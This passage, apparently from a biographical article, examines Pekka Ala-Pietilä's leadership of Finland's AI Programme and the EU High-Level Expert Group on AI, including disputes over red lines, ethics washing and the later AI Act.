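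The study produced a first trial version of the network and a plan for 2019–2023, but it also ran into a legal obstacle. EU data protection law lets people have their data moved from one organisation to another if the first collected it by consent or contract. Public authorities mostly collect data because a law requires or allows it, so this right does not cover most of their data. The steering group concluded that even a citizen's consent would often not make the transfer legal. It therefore proposed a "sandbox", a restricted trial with volunteers in which officials could test services while drafting new legislation. The next government was left to decide whether to build the full network.

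### What the programme started and what it recorded

The steering group acknowledged that its list included both actions the programme had started and actions "already being carried out independently", but it did not label each one. The table below sorts the best-known actions by origin, based on the two reports. Some of these classifications are open to judgement.

| Measure | Who ran it | The programme's part |
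|---|---|---|
| AI accelerator | Technology Industries of Finland | Proposed it in 2017 and planned it |
| Ethics challenge | The ethics sub-group | Started and ran it |
| AuroraAI | Ministry of Finance | Proposed a forerunner in 2017 |
| Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence | Aalto University, University of Helsinki, VTT | Called for such a centre in 2017 and supported it |
| Elements of AI, a free online course | University of Helsinki and the company Reaktor | Mainly recorded it |
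| AI Business, a funding programme | Business Finland, a state agency | Mainly recorded it |

The largest numbers in the final report are for measures in the lower half of the table. More than 100,000 people took Elements of AI within a few months, and AI Business gave 34 million euros to 115 projects in 2018. The measures that the programme clearly started were much smaller. Ala-Pietilä deserves credit for leading a group that started a few new projects and gave others publicity and political support, but not for everything in the report he signed.

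### Economic growth and public trust

In the preface to the final report, Ala-Pietilä and Lundström wrote that AI could help solve global problems, create wellbeing and boost growth, but would also create new ethical challenges. They wanted Finland to act quickly and to apply AI in a "human-centric and trust-generating way". They also passed on the participating companies' advice to spread an understanding of AI through the whole organisation, starting with top management, instead of setting up a separate AI unit.

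Officials may have drafted much of this, but it matches what he said elsewhere. In Finland.fi's *Finland is making the most of artificial intelligence*, he said the idea was to make AI easy for businesses to use and to support public services that anticipate people's needs. The goal was to "keep our country wealthy, our businesses competitive", the public sector effective and society working well. He added that the government knew AI would change people's jobs and wanted to understand how.

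The programme's steering group saw trust as good for growth. It argued that companies were holding back because they were unsure how laws and ethical principles applied to AI, so clear rules would encourage them to use it. This is convincing where customers can recognise and avoid products they distrust, but less so where a company profits from a practice that people do not notice or cannot escape. For such conflicts, the steering group recommended "balance", a national ethics council and industry self-regulation, but did not say which side should take priority. Ala-Pietilä faced the same question in Brussels, where he had been chairing the EU expert group since 2018.

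### The risks it discussed and the ones it left out

Although the programme was about competitiveness, its final report covers a wide range of risks, including job losses, disinformation, autonomous weapons and society's growing dependence on digital systems. It divides the security risks of AI into malicious use, attacks on AI systems (researchers had already fooled software that reads traffic signs) and errors by the systems themselves, such as those caused by biased data.

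It is less careful about a project it presents as a success. In 2017 and 2018, Tieto and the city of Espoo combined records on 520,000 people who had used the city's services, with their names and addresses encrypted. They built a model that used 280 factors to predict who would become a client of child protection services within five years. The steering group called the results encouraging, but gave no figure for the model's accuracy and did not discuss what a wrong prediction could mean for a family.

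The steering group also did not discuss whether people could keep control of much more capable AI. Kaski and two colleagues from VTT interviewed nine international experts for the report and wrote in their summary that AI might match or exceed human performance in most tasks within 20 to 50 years. The summary lists only economic consequences: less paid work, a smaller tax base and a need for new sources of income.

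### Finland in 2025

The final report ends with a vision of Finland in 2025 as a competitive country that attracts talent, with "the most relevantly educated" population and well-informed, independent citizens. The vision has no numerical targets, so it is hard to say whether Finland achieved it. The best baseline in the report is a 2018 survey of small and medium-sized companies, in which about 8 per cent were using or testing AI and another 24 per cent were looking into it.

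Finnish companies almost certainly use AI much more today, but even a large increase would not show that the programme caused it. Generative AI tools such as chatbots spread worldwide after 2022, three years after the programme ended, and companies would have adopted them anyway. Finland also started from a strong position, with a highly educated workforce and a digitalised economy. There is no obvious country to compare it with, since Sweden had its own AI strategy and Denmark had included AI in its digital strategy. The baseline is also a problem because it counts companies that were only testing AI. A better test would compare companies in the accelerator with similar ones outside it, but the first batches were too small for that to show much.

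Two of the vision's more specific predictions look wrong so far. The steering group imagined that consumers would increasingly prefer services that gave them control of their data to those of the global internet giants. It also hoped that Finland would gain an edge from AI methods that need little training data. The most widely used AI products of the following years came mainly from large American companies that trained their models on enormous amounts of data. Betting on methods that need little data was reasonable for a small country with many industrial companies, but the group did not anticipate where the biggest advances would come from.

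The steering group had asked for a public-private body to monitor progress after 2019. In November 2020 Lintilä launched a second programme, AI 4.0, which ran until March 2023 under another business figure, Jussi Herlin of the lift maker Kone. Lintilä evidently thought a steering group under a business chair was worth repeating. The programme concentrated on productivity and digital investment by companies, according to its activity report, *Toimintakertomus Tekoäly 4.0 -ohjelma* (2023). *Tekoäly 4.0 -ohjelma* (2021), the first interim report from the ministry (Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö), describes the "key results" set for measuring the programme's progress.

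Coordination within the government remained incomplete. In September 2025 the government's digital office sent the prime minister a memo on how to strengthen it (Valtioneuvosto, 2025).

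## Chairing the EU's expert group on AI, 2018–2020

On 9 March 2018 the European Commission invited applications for an expert group on AI, and nearly 500 people applied. The Commission chose 52 of them, from universities, companies and civil society, and announced the list on 14 June in *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). The notice named no chair, but officials had evidently chosen one, because the next day Davies (2018) reported in *Europe steps up focus on regulating AI* that Pekka Ala-Pietilä would head the group.

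The group first met in Brussels on 27 June, with 44 members present. Khalil Rouhana, a deputy director general at the Commission, opened the meeting, announced that Ala-Pietilä would be chair and let him run the rest of it. The European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018) do not record a vote or give reasons for the choice. In September, Sioli, the Commission's director for AI, wrote about the meeting in *First workshop of the High-Level Expert Group on AI* but did not explain the choice either.

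The Commission may have chosen Ala-Pietilä for his year leading Finland's AI Programme, his reputation in the technology industry, or his long experience chairing boards. Because the Commission chose him, rather than the group's members, he owed the post to the body that his group advised.

### The chair's part in the work

EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists the group's official tasks, which included proposing ethics guidelines and helping the Commission prepare laws and policies, though the group could not make law itself.

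The Commission had also decided much of how the group would work. At the first meeting, its officials set out what the group had to write, the deadlines, and a division into two working groups, one on ethics and one on policy and investment. Rouhana, not Ala-Pietilä, asked for volunteers to chair these. Two computer scientists, Nozha Boujemaa and Barry O'Sullivan, became the chairs for ethics and policy respectively, according to slides that group member Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, showed at the European Parliament in March 2019. Ala-Pietilä therefore did not lead the working group that drafted the Ethics Guidelines. His part was to get all 52 members to agree on the draft.

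According to the minutes of the first meeting, he chaired two sessions in which members split into four groups, ranked themes for ethics and then for policy, and reported back. At the end he went over the deadlines, urged everyone to move quickly, and asked for ideas for a sub-group on what should count as AI, which he stressed had to be efficient. He also encouraged members to draw on their existing networks, as he had done in Finland. The minutes record no opinion of his about AI itself.

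The issues behind the group's later disputes came up that same day. Some members worried about particular uses of AI, such as military systems, and wanted to limit them. Someone argued that an ethical framework needed a legal one alongside it to protect consumers, and the Commission agreed that putting the framework into practice would have to cover legal protections. Members also wanted a text that was simple to apply and would not lead to too much or too little regulation.

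### Four documents in two years

The group sent its first draft of the Ethics Guidelines to the Commission on 18 December 2018. While the draft was out for public comment, Köszegi, a group member and professor of labour science in Vienna, wrote that the group's discussions were "intense, difficult and at times emotional". Comments closed on 1 February 2019, and members then had three meetings in under five weeks to revise the text. According to Metzinger's slides, the aim was "consensus in principle" on each chapter.

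The final Ethics Guidelines came out on 8 April 2019. They set seven requirements for AI systems: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Companies that ignore the Guidelines face no penalty. In the mostly critical article *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta found them remarkably concrete compared with earlier voluntary codes. For example, developers should assess whether a system affects fundamental rights such as free expression before they start building it, and people should be able to demand an explanation when an AI system has a decisive effect on their lives. Researchers did not yet know how to provide such explanations reliably.

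In June 2019 the group presented 33 policy and investment recommendations, and the European Commission extended its mandate by a year. Organisations then tested the assessment list included at the end of the Guidelines. *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Stix, 2021) describes 50 day-long interviews with companies, two surveys and an online forum for comments. The group used the responses to produce a self-assessment checklist for developers, which it presented in July 2020 with a report on applying its recommendations in public services, healthcare and manufacturing. The group's mandate ended that month.

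Some members had to give up proposals they cared about so that the group could reach consensus. Philipp Slusallek, a German computer scientist, repeatedly asked the group to support a "CERN for AI", a single large European research centre modelled on the physics laboratory near Geneva. According to members interviewed for *We Need a CERN for AI*, some colleagues thought that politicians would never agree on a site, or that AI research did not need a central facility. The group left the idea out of its 2019 reports, but the Commission proposed something similar in its White Paper on AI in February 2020.

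### The removal of the red lines

Metzinger's proposal also failed. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online shop Zalando, were responsible for defining red lines, uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. They held several workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens as in China, automatic facial recognition, and covert AI systems.

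Klöver and Fanta report that industry representatives then pushed to remove the term from the whole document. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, singled out Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, who declined to comment. The final text contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". It refers to "tensions" between ethical principles, which developers should weigh up and document.

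In "Ethics washing made in Europe", an op-ed for the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel, Metzinger wrote that he first realised his list was unwelcome when Ala-Pietilä gently asked him whether they could take out the phrase "non-negotiable". In his account, industry representatives and other members who wanted a "positive vision" then insisted on deleting "red lines" as well.

This is one man's memory of a conversation, and he was on the losing side. But he published it as soon as the Guidelines came out, he named Ala-Pietilä, and the phrase did disappear, so it is probably accurate. Ala-Pietilä's motive is harder to establish, and Klöver and Fanta's article includes no response from him. Any chair with a few weeks to get 52 people to agree would look for the words that most of them objected to. Industry also wanted the change, which suited technology companies including SAP, on whose supervisory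 board he sat. Whatever his reason, he helped shape the content of the Guidelines.

The consensus method made the red lines even harder to agree on. A group can agree on an absolute prohibition only if it persuades everyone who might want an exception, whereas calling an issue a "tension" commits nobody to anything. With so many members from industry, a list of bans had little chance unless the group was willing to publish it along with the objections. It could have done this, since it recorded a disagreement about long-term risks the same way.

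In the extracts from his op-ed in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger calls the Guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", and dismisses "trustworthy AI" as conceptual nonsense because only people can be trustworthy. Yet he also considered them the best text in the world on the subject, and said that the United States and China had nothing comparable. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes another passage in which Metzinger calls their legal basis in European fundamental values excellent. Haggstrom had helped Metzinger write some text that the group did not use, and shared his disappointment.

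### Long-term risks in a footnote

The group also cut a section on long-term risks, and this time the strongest known objections came from academics. Metzinger and others had warned that AI systems might one day become intelligent enough to act independently, or develop consciousness or a morality of their own. Metzinger thought this very unlikely but did not want to ignore it. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. Only a footnote survived. It lists superintelligence and artificial consciousness among the long-term risks that some members took seriously, though "many others consider this unrealistic".

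The objectors may have feared that talk of conscious machines would make the whole document look like science fiction. But the section combined consciousness with loss of control, and people could lose control of a very capable system whether or not it was conscious. The group could have kept the warning about control and dropped the rest. EU lawmakers later took loss of control more seriously. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and its preamble mentions problems of control among them.

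Klöver and Fanta do not report which side Ala-Pietilä took. The subject got very little space in the group's main reports, as it had in Finland.

### Industry's seats and the chair's place at SAP

Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies and three from industry associations, which together made up half of the group's 52 members. Only four members were experts in ethics, and none was an academic specialist in data protection. Metzinger's slides also put the number from companies at 23, with 19 from academia and 10 from civil society.

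These totals depend on how one classifies the members. Davies, writing the day after the appointments, counted only 17 from companies and another seven as consultants or independent experts. Davies even worried that the private sector had too few seats, and regretted the absence of Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook.

The objection to Ala-Pietilä himself was that he sat on SAP's supervisory board. Klöver and Fanta argued that the company in effect had three representatives: its AI expert Markus Noga, the lobby group Digitaleurope, and the chair. His board seat was public, since Davies had listed it in June 2018, but disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. Members of a German supervisory board must act in the company's interest, and binding rules on AI would affect SAP's products. Klöver and Fanta do not mention his post at Netcompany, which raised the same problem.

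It is difficult to show that the SAP seat changed anything. The one intervention Metzinger describes would have pleased most of the companies in the group, not SAP in particular. The stronger complaint is that the chair came from industry, as did half the members, when the Commission could have picked an academic or appointed two chairs from different backgrounds. That was the Commission's decision more than Ala-Pietilä's, though he could have declined. In June 2026 The Good Lobby (2026) and three other organisations made much the same objection to the EU's new envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of Siemens.

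### Ethics washing and the AI Act

In his slides, Metzinger defined ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. His account of the group became a standard example, and *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) calls it "particularly striking".

The group was also mandated to advise on regulation, but it suspended that discussion in November 2018 because members feared that the Guidelines would not be ready in time. Klöver and Fanta pointed out that this suited Digitaleurope and its companies. The interruption lasted only months, however, and in its June 2019 recommendations the group did use the term "red lines" and named some uses of AI it wanted to prohibit. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) notes that this weakened the charge of ethics washing, but still considers it significant that the Guidelines had left the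 term out.

Metzinger and another member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, were still dissatisfied a year later. They complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had written its White Paper without direct input from the group and that members had to read about it in the press. The White Paper ignored autonomous weapons and the group's proposal for 720 university chairs in AI ethics. They concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf". Ala-Pietilä had no more influence on the White Paper than they did, unless the Commission consulted him privately.

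They did praise one of its proposals, to check high-risk AI systems before they go on sale, and this became the core of the AI Act. Stix writes that in its first legislative plans, the Commission based the obligations for high-risk systems on the Guidelines' seven requirements. The preamble of the finished Act refers to the Guidelines and lists the seven as non-binding principles, while the binding rules are in the Act's articles.

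Some of the red lines also returned in the Act. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Red Line Challenge* lists several of its prohibitions, and the table compares the Act with the four examples that Klöver and Fanta give from Metzinger and Bergmann's list.

| Proposed red line | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Prohibits social scoring |
| Automatic identification by face | Prohibits untargeted scraping of images for face databases; restricts live identification by police in public places, with exceptions |
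| AI systems that operate in disguise | Requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI; prohibits harmful manipulation |
| Research on autonomous weapons | Does not apply to military AI |

The most serious version of the charge, that ethics would replace law, turned out to be wrong. Metzinger had written in 2019 that only the next Commission could realistically draw red lines, and to some extent it did. The Guidelines were only one cause, since the EU spent years negotiating the Act and many others had called for the same bans. But lawmakers did use the Guidelines to write the Act, so it is hard to call them a substitute for regulation. The charge is more accurate about what happened inside the group, where members who wanted fewer firm commitments got their way.

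The binding rules have also been slow to take effect. The prohibitions have applied since February 2025, but most of the high-risk rules, the part closest to the Guidelines, were originally due to apply in August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, proposed to postpone them. The rules would then apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

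Negotiators did not agree on the whole package on 28 April 2026 and scheduled another round for 6 May, according to the Council of the European Union (2026). The agenda also included new bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Under the proposed dates, companies would first have to meet the high-risk rules more than eight years after the group published its Guidelines. But the wish to postpone the rules arose long after the group disbanded, so its debate about ethics can hardly be the main cause of the delay.

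### The case for global cooperation

Metzinger saw the Guidelines as a first draft for a global agreement. He thought the agreement would have to include China and the United States, because otherwise AI development would move to wherever the rules were loosest. Ala-Pietilä also argued for international cooperation on governing AI in *A Framework for Global Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence and Its Governance* (2021), a book chapter he wrote with Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar who had worked with the expert group as a Commission official. The chapter is better evidence of his own opinions than the Guidelines are, since only two people had to agree on it. He and Metzinger had disagreed about how firm the Guidelines should be, but both thought that Europe could not deal with AI alone.
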